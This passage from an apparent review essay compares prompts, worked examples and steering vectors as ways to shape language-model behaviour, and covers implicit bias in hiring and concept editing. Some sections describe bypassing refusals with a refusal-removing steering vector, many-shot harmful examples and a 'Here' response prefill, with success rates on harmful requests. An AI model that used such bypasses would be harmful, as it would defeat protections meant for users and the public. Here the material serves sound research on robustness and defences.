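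Yang and colleagues used a lenient threshold, including a head if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Their result is still compatible with that of Davidson and colleagues, because the task-naming heads differ from those that produce function vectors. Instructions and examples may activate different heads and still contribute to a shared representation of the task.

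This representation could be where the evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' equation accumulates. As Yang and colleagues added examples, more task-naming heads became active and their outputs grew stronger. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy. They could also bypass the prompt by strengthening these heads directly. When they moderately strengthened the heads that named Python, a model that had been writing JavaScript switched to Python in 90% of cases. When they strengthened the heads too much, the model repeated the word "Python", much as very strong steering makes a model's answers break down. This shows that an internal intervention can work through heads that both kinds of prompt use.

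However, tasks involving capital cities, plurals and programming languages are much narrower than dispositions. A model can represent "opposite" with a single word, but caution or narcissism might have no comparably simple representation.

### Does the Bayesian model also cover instructions?

The simplest extension would give an instruction a constant effect, h:

log-odds = a·m + b + h + γN^(1−α)

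In the worked example, an instruction with h = 2 would reduce the number of examples needed from 16 to 4, as steering did. The equation would cover instructions if h stayed the same at every steering strength and number of examples.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, show that instructions and examples can affect a model to very different degrees even when they convey the same information. They told models how often a biased coin lands on heads, then measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Models without instruction training largely ignored the stated figure and generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Instruction-trained models did better, especially when the coin always landed the same way. Showing Llama-3.1-8B as few as three flips instead noticeably improved its predictions, with or without instruction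 training.

For models without instruction training, h may therefore be close to zero even when examples work well. This fits a further finding by Davidson and colleagues that, in the OLMo-2 family, function vectors from instructions became more effective after the developers trained the models to follow instructions and prefer better responses. Function vectors from examples already worked before this training.

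A good fit to the equation doesn't show that models are ideal Bayesian reasoners either. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters predict a coin's next flip as they saw up to 100 flips. Smaller models often changed their predictions too little, and larger ones often became too certain. Bigelow and colleagues' equation can still fit models that make such errors because they estimate γ and α separately for each model. If every example counted fully, α would be 0, and the worked example would need four examples instead of 16.

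Heyman and Vandeputte's results on format rules can be used to check roughly whether the effects of instructions and steering are additive. Gemma-2-2B followed 10.6% of the rules with neither, 54.9% with a single-layer replacement trained to reproduce the instructed responses, and 66.8% with the instruction. The replacement therefore added 2.3 to the log-odds of following a rule, and the instruction added 2.8. If these effects were additive, the two together would have reached about 95%, but they reached 83.2%. In the three other models, the additive prediction was 97–99% and the actual figures were between 85.5% and 93.1%.

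The shortfall could mean that instructions and steering partly duplicate each other, but it could also come from averaging over different kinds of rule. If a model could never follow a tenth of the rules, no combination of methods would get it above 90%, even if their effects on the remaining rules added up fully. An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating Bigelow and colleagues' tests with instructions that range from mild to forceful, and measuring the model's choices as well as its self-reports.

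## Can any prompt reproduce a steered state?

A prompt can sometimes match a steering vector's effect on behaviour, but it almost certainly can't reproduce the activations exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that the probability of a steered activation matching that of any prompt is zero. Their proof doesn't establish whether a prompt can bring a model close to the steered state.

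### Why an exact match has probability zero

A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, as von Strauss (2025) emphasises in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Without a maximum length, prompts would still be countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) explains that this is possible because there are finitely many sequences of each length, so they can be listed one length at a time. Activations consist of real numbers, which no such list could cover, so there are many possible activations that no prompt produces, and these make up most of the total.

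*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations. "Almost surely" means with probability 1. For example, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be exactly 0.5, although it could be. The randomness in the theorem comes from the model's weights, which developers set to random values before training.

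The proof relies on activations being a real-analytic function of the weights. Near any point, such a function equals an infinite sum of the form a + bx + cx² + …, as polynomials and exponentials do. If a real-analytic function is not zero everywhere, the points where it is zero take up no volume. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and two prompts give the activations w² and 2w. Their difference, w² − 2w, is zero only if w is 0 or 2, and a randomly drawn weight has zero probability of being either value. The activations 0 and max(0, w) are equal for every negative w, but the proof does not cover them because max(0, w) is not real-analytic.

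Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training by gradient descent almost surely does not produce weights that make two different prompts collide, meaning that they give the same internal state. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's ordinary activation. If the steering vector is random, the probability that this distance is exactly zero is 0 for any one prompt. Prompts are countable, so adding these probabilities over all prompts still gives 0. This step would fail for an uncountable set. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of equalling any particular value, even though it always equals some value.

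Experimenters compute real steering vectors from the model's own activations, so the vectors are not random. In the earlier example with one friendly text at (4, 1) and one hostile text at (1, 3), the vector was (3, −2). Adding it to the hostile text's activation gives (4, 1), the same activation as the friendly text. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors excludes such cases by requiring at least two texts in each set and assuming that their lengths and tokens vary.

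An experimenter could still choose a steering vector that forces a match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues proved that the match almost surely breaks at the next. Suppose matching at the first token takes the vector (3, −2) and matching at the next takes (1, 1). Steering adds (3, −2) at both tokens, so the activations don't match at the second.

The proof depends on prompts being made of real tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) showed that if inputs can be any vectors of numbers, GPT-style models almost always have some input that produces any given output. Mishra and colleagues therefore exclude "soft" prompts, which consist of such vectors, from their claim.

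### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small instruction-trained models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and another that gave the models an "evil" persona, and they tested each vector on ten prompts.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. It recovered every prompt from ordinary activations, where the distance between the correct token's activation and the recorded one was close to zero. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the closest token's activation was far from the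 steered one. Since a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, trying the whole vocabulary at the first position rules out every prompt that would have to match from its first token onwards.

Choosing the token nearest to the steered activation at each position mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering, and the model then gave its usual unsteered response. One possible reason is that steering moves activations in a direction that has little to do with which token is present. For example, if the original token is at (0, 0), another token is at (3, 0) and steering adds (0, 10), the steered activation is 10 from the original token and about 10.4 from the other, and the original stays nearest however strong the steering is.

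A matching prompt might also be longer than the original, so in the second search Mishra and colleagues placed 1 to 64 examples before a harmful request. Each example showed a harmful request and a steered model's answer to it. They then compared the activations at the final request and its response with the steered activations, using the same response text in both cases.

In Llama, the distance between the model's activations and the steered state was smallest with no examples and grew as the researchers added them. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing even though its activations were further from the steered state. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering overcome refusal by different internal means.

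Distance alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and a prompt with 64 examples moves it from (0, 0) to (5, 2). The prompt moves the activation as far in the steering direction as steering does, but the activation ends up 5 units from the steered state, having started 2 units away. Measuring the projection onto the steering vector would separate movement in the steering direction from movement in other directions.

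### The same behaviour does not require the same state

The theorem applies to any random steering vector, including one too small to change a single word of the model's output. So we can't infer how unusual a state is, or how the model will behave in it, from the fact that no prompt can reproduce it. Two paraphrases of an instruction also almost surely produce different activations. If the same disposition required identical activations, two prompts would almost never produce the same disposition.

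Exact equality is also an idealisation, because computers round numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's activations each contain 4,096 numbers, so if a computer stores each number in 16 bits, there are 2^65,536 possible activations at a given layer. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some must share their last activation. Such collisions seem very rare among the prompts that researchers test. Von Strauss found none with activations rounded to 8 bits and a few at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues got similar results from their searches with a 4-bit version of Llama, but their theorem does not cover rounding.

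Identical text can come from different internal states. Llama-3.2-1B could copy a steered response word for word when told to, but its activations still differed from those produced by steering.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes a search for text that comes close to a steered state. The experimenter adds an "answer in German" vector at four layers and records the activations at the tokens between the user's prompt and the response. An algorithm swaps tokens in a suffix to the prompt, keeping changes that bring the unsteered activations closer to the recorded ones. The resulting suffix reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the activations only had to be similar, and only at a few tokens. Answering in German is an easy case, since a plain instruction can usually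 achieve it.

Heyman and Vandeputte also aimed for similar rather than identical activations when they trained steering to imitate an instruction. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close ordinary steering vectors can bring a model to a state that some prompt produces. They object to treating worked examples and steering as equivalent, as the Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues does. But that account predicts answers and does not require identical activations.

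Mishra and colleagues draw the narrower practical conclusion that success with steering does not show what prompts can do. They tested this by forcing responses to begin with "Here", which discourages a refusal. The table shows how often models answered 572 harmful requests without a standard refusal phrase. The last model had received latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed.

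| Model | No intervention | Response starts with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In the two ordinary Llama models, the single word "Here" did nearly as much as steering. After the additional training, steering still worked but the word did not. This supports the narrower conclusion more directly than the theorem does, although another prompt might have worked. Avoiding refusal phrases is also a crude measure, since a response can avoid them without giving any harmful help.

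### Different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different steering vectors have the same effect on a model's behaviour. They conclude that if a vector makes a model more polite, this effect alone does not justify calling the vector the model's disposition towards politeness.

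Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, and its politeness depends on their sum. Adding any of the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 3) raises the sum by 2. The first two are at right angles, and the third points partly away from the first. An experimenter who sees only the politeness scores cannot tell which vector the model itself uses, if it uses any of them.

For a full model, Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the effect of a small steering vector d on the scores for possible next tokens as

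change in scores ≈ m·Jd

where the matrix J records how much each score changes with each number in the activation. If another vector d₀ has no effect, so that Jd₀ = 0, then

J(d + d₀) = Jd + Jd₀ = Jd

Adding any multiple of d₀ therefore gives another vector with the same effect. In the example, J is (1, 1), and adding d₀ = (−2, 2) turns (2, 0) into (0, 2).

The argument needs a d₀ that has no effect for any prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86–94% of the dimensions of activation space are inert, but they infer this from how little activations vary along them. They acknowledge they have not proved that these are the directions in which J has no effect.

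They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the usual difference-of-means vector with the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. Average trait scores under the two vectors differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the similarity was −0.54 and the scores differed by 0.19. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect, though they report that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended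 direction.

Their other results show that vectors with similar trait scores can still differ in other ways. When they made the added vector as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's next-token scores about as much as steering did (118 versus 113 for truthfulness). In a separate test with different kinds of prompts, adding a perpendicular vector changed some truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it could also be a real difference between the vectors.

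Even so, the results weaken the claim that a particular vector is the disposition. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional", meaning that a vector can control a trait without revealing how the model represents it. The same problem affects comparisons with prompts. Suppose an instruction adds (0, 2) to the model's activations, a steering vector adds (2, 0), and both make the model equally polite. The instruction's projection onto the vector is zero, but that can't show that the instruction acts on a separate disposition. Nor can equal politeness show that both act on the same one, because the model's other choices might depend only on the first number, in which case the vector would change them and the instruction would not.

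## Why do internal edits remove biases that instructions leave in place?

In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models instructed not to discriminate still favoured some applicants by race and gender, and concept editing removed most of the difference. One explanation is that the edit removed information the decisions depended on, while under the instructions the models were only told to ignore it. This explanation is simpler and fits the results better than the idea that the models have an implicit attitude that instructions can't change. The instructions may also have been too weak, which nobody has tested properly.

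### Stereotypes in word association

Some language models reject stereotypes when asked about them but reproduce them in indirect tests, which led to the idea that models have implicit attitudes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 questions that it could answer only by relying on a stereotype, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough. In 98% of cases, it correctly answered that it didn't have enough information.

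They then adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about weddings and half about offices. It has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

bias = (Julia's wedding words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1

A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall association, and −1 means every pairing goes against the stereotype.

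In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When choosing between "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant words with "white", for a score of 1.

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations on 19 of 21 topics, mostly in the stereotypical direction. Later models show them too. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 15 topics that had shown consistent bias before. The average scores were between 0.41 and 0.59 when the models answered without reasoning step by step. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of some of the models.

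Word associations matter partly because they are linked to decisions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive position. In a combined test of associations and decisions, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the word pairings already in its context could have directly influenced its decision.

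The direct and indirect tests also differ in form. A model can decline to agree with a stereotype, but the association test makes it choose a name for every word. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased. So part of the gap between what GPT-4 endorses and what it does probably comes from having to compare two people.

### How far does a persona prompt reach?

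If associations belong to a separate disposition, a prompt might change how a model describes itself without changing its associations. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote 12 persona prompts, each describing someone high or low in one of six personality traits. The prompt for high agreeableness, for example, described a person who forgives wrongs and judges others leniently. They measured the prompts' effects on four tasks.

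| Task | Measure | Effect of the personas |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire | Moved as instructed in almost every case |
| Question answering | Stereotyped answers where the text doesn't contain the answer | Bias stayed the same or grew |
| Free text | Differences in tone between texts about different groups | Tone changed, but most differences between groups did not |
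| Word association | The score from Bai and colleagues | Almost no change |

The question-answering score multiplies the share of wrong answers by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype:

score = 100 × (share of answers that are wrong) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If 40% of answers are wrong and three-quarters of those fit the stereotype, the score is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on race and gender but 70 on physical appearance. With a persona low in honesty and humility, Llama scored 100 on physical appearance, so every answer was wrong and fit the stereotype. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreeable and honest personas reduced bias, but they found no persona that did so consistently.

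In free text, the difference in GPT-4o-mini's tone between racial groups fell from 0.15 to 0.04 under the high-agreeableness persona, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference between religious groups grew by 0.10 under the high-emotionality persona. Most of the 144 comparisons showed no reliable change.

The results don't fully fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that persona prompts have weaker effects on deeper measures. Personas had a large, though harmful, effect on question answering. Word association, the deepest measure in their scheme, was also poorly suited to detecting a change, because the average scores without a persona were already 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, and the models always gave their most probable answer. If a persona lowered the probability of pairing "guilty" with "black" from 0.99 to 0.60, the log-odds would fall from 4.6 to 0.4, but the model would still give the same answer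 and the score wouldn't change.

Word association also may not be deeper at all. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish where a bias is located (in a model's internal representations or its outputs) from how openly the model expresses it. Word pairings are outputs too, and at best a proxy for internal representations. The experiment is still good evidence that a kinder persona doesn't make a model fairer. But none of the personas mentioned bias, and the researchers didn't test whether an internal intervention would do better.

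### Four instructions in a realistic hiring task

Karvonen and Marks did test instructions about bias, and compared them with an internal intervention. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model saw one résumé at a time and answered yes or no to whether the company should interview the applicant. Each prompt contained one of four instructions:

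- Legal reminder: discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and the company doesn't want political bias either.
- Two-way ban: demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, and this includes "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups".
- Hidden assumptions: the model should check whether a missing requirement is really necessary or might unfairly exclude protected groups.
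- Fairness statement: three paragraphs on equal opportunity, with a warning that a hiring system can favour one group even with good intentions.

With a simple prompt, the average racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models, which had 12 to 27 billion parameters. Realistic prompts described an employer such as Meta or General Motors, using text from its careers page, and some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these prompts, average gaps reached 12 points, and some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

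Part of this increase comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. The same difference in log-odds produces a larger percentage-point gap when acceptance rates are near 50% than when they are near 100%, and Mistral Small 24B accepted about 87% of applicants with the simple prompt but 40% with the Meta prompt. With the simple prompt, the log-odds gap between Black and White applicants was 0.17, which would equal about 4 percentage points at the lower acceptance rate. The actual gap with the Meta prompt was 11.6 points, or 0.49 in log-odds, so the realistic details did increase the bias, but the high acceptance rate in the simple test had also made the existing bias look smaller.

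Whenever the realistic details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language.

### Editing race and gender in the activations

The edit is the affine form of concept editing, which moves every activation to the midpoint between two groups along one direction. Karvonen and Marks carried it out in three steps at each layer:

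1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring or lending, in versions that differ in the person's race or gender. Average the activations for each group over all tokens, which gives r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across activations, σ: w = (r₊ − r₋)/(σ + 0.0001).
3. Scale w to length 1, and make the affine edit along it at every token while the model reads and answers the hiring prompt. The edits for race and gender apply together.

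The division in step 2 gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose the group averages differ by (2, 2), but the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has one of 10. Dividing gives roughly (2, 0.2), so the direction depends mostly on the first number. This weighting helped limit the damage to general ability in the Gemma-3 models.

The table shows racial gaps under the Meta prompt, in percentage points, for the two models with the largest bias. A positive gap means the model favoured Black applicants, and a negative gap means it favoured White applicants.

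| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Mistral, with editing | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 12B, with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 14.4 | −3.2 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Two-way ban | 4.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Hidden assumptions | 14.9 | −1.8 | 7.2 | −2.7 |
| Fairness statement | 13.0 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 11.6 | −0.6 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

The 2.5-point limit on the gap after editing applies to averages over the four instructions, and these averages were typically under 1 point. They slightly understate the gaps under individual instructions, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The largest gap left under a single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women. Even so, editing reduced the racial gap in all eight combinations in the table.

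The edit slightly lowered MMLU scores and changed how many applicants the models accepted. With the simple prompt, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B's average rate rose from 54% to 67%, and Mistral's fell from 40% to 33%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute these larger changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. Under the legal reminder, Gemma-3 12B accepted 43% of White applicants and 56% of Black applicants. After the edit, it accepted 72% and 73%, so the edit nearly closed the gap and also made the model much more likely to accept applicants from either group. The higher acceptance rate alone doesn't explain the smaller gap, because at that rate the old difference in log-odds would still have produced a gap of about 10 points.

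### When more attention to race reduces bias

In a different experiment, making race more prominent inside a model reduced its bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their implicit prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Their explicit prompts asked how strongly it agreed that such words belonged together. They matched the two kinds of prompt for wording, length and content, which removes many of the differences in form between explicit and implicit tests.

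| Llama 3 70B | Biased answers, explicit prompts | Biased answers, implicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After alignment training | 8.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score near 0% on the explicit prompts and 50% on the implicit ones. Training moved the two scores in opposite directions, so a single factor that raises both cannot explain the result. The second factor need not be another attitude, because "black" and "white" can also mean colours. When Sun and colleagues used names that signal race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model linked Black people with the negative words in 38.5% of cases. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, the model linked "black" with the negative words in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as with no clarification.

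They checked this interpretation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, these activations pushed the answer towards colour about as much as activations from prompts explicitly about colour. In the model without alignment training, they did not strongly favour either answer.

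Sun and colleagues then stored the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the same words' activations in the association prompts. This lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and doing so after layer 18 had little or no effect. Fine-tuning the model to read the ambiguous words as racial terms lowered the share further, to 42.4%. It also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained.

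The 8B model's explicit bias was 61.1%, so it is a poor example of a model that gives fair answers but has hidden bias. The researchers also counted a pairing as biased whenever a reader could take it as racial, even if the model was treating the words as colours. GPT-4's perfect score for "black" and unpleasant words may partly reflect the same ambiguity. Apsel and Jones raise a similar doubt about words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light".

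Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralising race, while Sun and colleagues did so by emphasising it. Both results would make sense if safety-trained models lean away from a stereotype once they recognise that race is involved. In the hiring task, the names make race obvious, the models favour Black applicants, and neutralising race removes that preference. In the association task, a model that reads "black" as a colour doesn't lean away from the stereotype unless the edit emphasises race.

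Nobody has tested this account by trying both interventions on both tasks, and some results count against it. GPT-4 favoured the White candidate for the executive job even though the prompt stated both candidates' races. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the same kind of decision test to medicine, and 66.4% of valid decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group. These tests force a model to give one of two people the worse option, whereas the hiring study let it accept or reject each applicant separately. The direction of the bias may depend on that difference.

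### Is a separate implicit attitude to blame?

If the hiring decisions expressed the attitude that word association tests are supposed to reveal, they should have harmed Black applicants and women, but they favoured both groups. If the models instead have a hidden preference for these groups, the association tests must measure something else. Attributing a separate attitude to the models for each task leads to the same problem as with the smokers whose three attitude tests disagreed.

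Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. It described one engineer's military background as a sign of discipline under the name Tamika Williams, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker partly because the experience was mainly in government and the military. The explanations left out something that affected the decisions, but that doesn't establish a separate, hidden attitude. A single disposition could produce both the decisions and the explanations, just as a person with one attitude can give a more acceptable reason for acting on it.

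Adding demographic information would test for a hidden attitude more directly than removing it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test for credit decisions that look even-handed. The experimenter takes the difference between two demographic groups' average activations, adds it to the model's activations or subtracts it from them, and counts how many decisions change in each case. If the model treats the groups alike, the two counts should be about the same. A lopsided result would reveal a bias that was not visible in the ordinary decisions. To show that this bias is separate from the model's explicit attitude, the experimenter would also have to apply the same vectors while the model answers direct questions about the groups.

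### Did the edit remove the information the decision used?

In the hiring study, the paired résumés differed only in the signals of race and gender. If an edit removes those signals completely, the model has to make the same decision about both. Suppose the log-odds of an interview are

q + k·r

where q is the strength of the résumé, r is +1 for a Black applicant and −1 for a White one, and k is how much race affects the decision. With q = −0.4 and k = 0.25, the model interviews 46% of Black applicants and 34% of White applicants. The table compares an instruction that halves k with an edit that sets r to 0.

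| Condition | k | r | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.25 | +1 or −1 | 46% | 34% |
| Instruction | 0.125 | +1 or −1 | 43% | 37% |
| Edit | 0.25 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

In this example, k resembles an attitude because it determines how the model responds when it recognises an applicant's race. The edit equalises interview rates without changing k. The instruction does change k, but a gap of 6 points remains. Someone who looked only at interview rates might therefore conclude that the edit had changed the underlying disposition, when only the instruction had.

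The edited model is like a hiring manager who reads anonymous résumés. Equal decisions would show that the manager no longer knows the applicants' race, but not whether the manager is still prejudiced. Deleting names from a prompt is the equivalent, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites this as a recommended safeguard. It also cites work in which hobbies and references to languages brought bias back after researchers had removed the names.

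An internal edit can reduce bias from some clues that would remain after names are deleted. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. The historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The average gap was up to 7.6 points in favour of applicants from the historically Black colleges. The same edit, built from texts that didn't involve these colleges, reduced the gap to about 2 points or less. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but an edit aimed at race and gender would be unlikely to close a gap unrelated to either.

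This is good evidence that the edit removes a general signal of race and not just the effect of particular names, but it doesn't establish that the signal is gone. Karvonen and Marks aimed to neutralise its influence on decisions, and accept that a model may keep other knowledge about demographic groups. Asking an edited model to guess each applicant's race would help show how the edit works. If the model guessed no better than chance, the edit probably worked by removing the information. If it guessed well and still treated the groups equally, the edit must have changed how the decision used race, which would be closer to changing a disposition.

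### Were the instructions too weak?

The wording of the instruction made a large difference in Mistral, where the gap was 4.1 points under the two-way ban and 14.9 under the instruction about hidden assumptions. Two of the four instructions, the two-way ban and the fairness statement, explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, which was the bias the models had. But the fairness statement still left a gap of 13.0 points, and the two-way ban left 9.9 in Gemma-3 12B. So a more specific instruction can help, but none of the four worked reliably.

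Other studies have also found that prompts don't reliably reduce bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a statement in favour of diversity, or a request for reasons, to hiring prompts did not consistently reduce gender bias compared with the original prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites evidence that small changes in a prompt often shift the bias or reverse it. Concluding from four instructions that prompting can't work is therefore as risky as relying on any one instruction.

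An instruction not to discriminate is also hard to follow when the model sees one résumé at a time, because it can't check whether it would have made the same decision about Todd as about Tamika. It can only adjust for a bias it might have, as Anna did on the questionnaire about her attitude to a social group, and it may adjust too far. If so, the instructions could have caused some of the preference for Black and female applicants.

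The hiring study can't rule this out, because every condition it reports includes one of the four instructions. We don't know whether the instructions reduced the bias in the realistic setting, increased it or had no effect. The edited models received the instructions too, so the study compares an instruction alone with an instruction plus editing.

The two methods also differed in strength. The edit acted on every token at every layer, while the instruction was a passage of text placed before a long description of the company and the résumé. Karvonen and Marks didn't report repeating the instruction after the résumé, or giving the model worked examples in which paired applicants receive the same decision. A fairer test would start with no instruction and increase the number of such examples, as Bigelow and colleagues did with personas. If the gap shrank steadily towards zero, prompting could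 affect whatever produces the bias, and the original instructions were too weak. If the gap levelled off well above zero while editing still closed it, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the bias has a source prompts can't affect.

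## When does the prompt work better than the vector?

In the hiring tests an internal edit worked better than four instructions, but in broader comparisons the prompt usually works better. Its advantage is largest when the target is specific, such as the life of a particular scientist or an exact phrase. For broad tendencies such as extraversion, the two methods work about equally well. When a prompt and a vector push the model in opposite directions, either can have the stronger effect. The steered models in these studies have 2 to 70 billion parameters, except for one with 122 billion.

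### Prompting leads on 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with eight kinds of steering in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. They tried to get each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to ordinary requests. For prompting, they used instructions to include the concept, written by another language model. For steering, they tried 14 strengths on half of the requests and used the best one on the other half.

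A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A steered model that writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the request therefore scores zero.

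The table gives average scores for five of the methods. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Each feature has its own direction, which an experimenter can use as a steering vector.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
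| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Vector trained on example answers | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did much better in the larger model, while the usual difference-of-means vector did not improve at all.

Wu and colleagues also used the vectors to detect concepts, by measuring how far a text's activations lay along each vector. Given one text with the concept and one without, the difference-of-means vector ranked them correctly about 94% of the time, about as often as a language model asked to rate the texts (93%). The weak steering scores therefore don't mean that the vectors point in the wrong direction. A vector can detect a concept reliably and still work poorly for making the model write about it.

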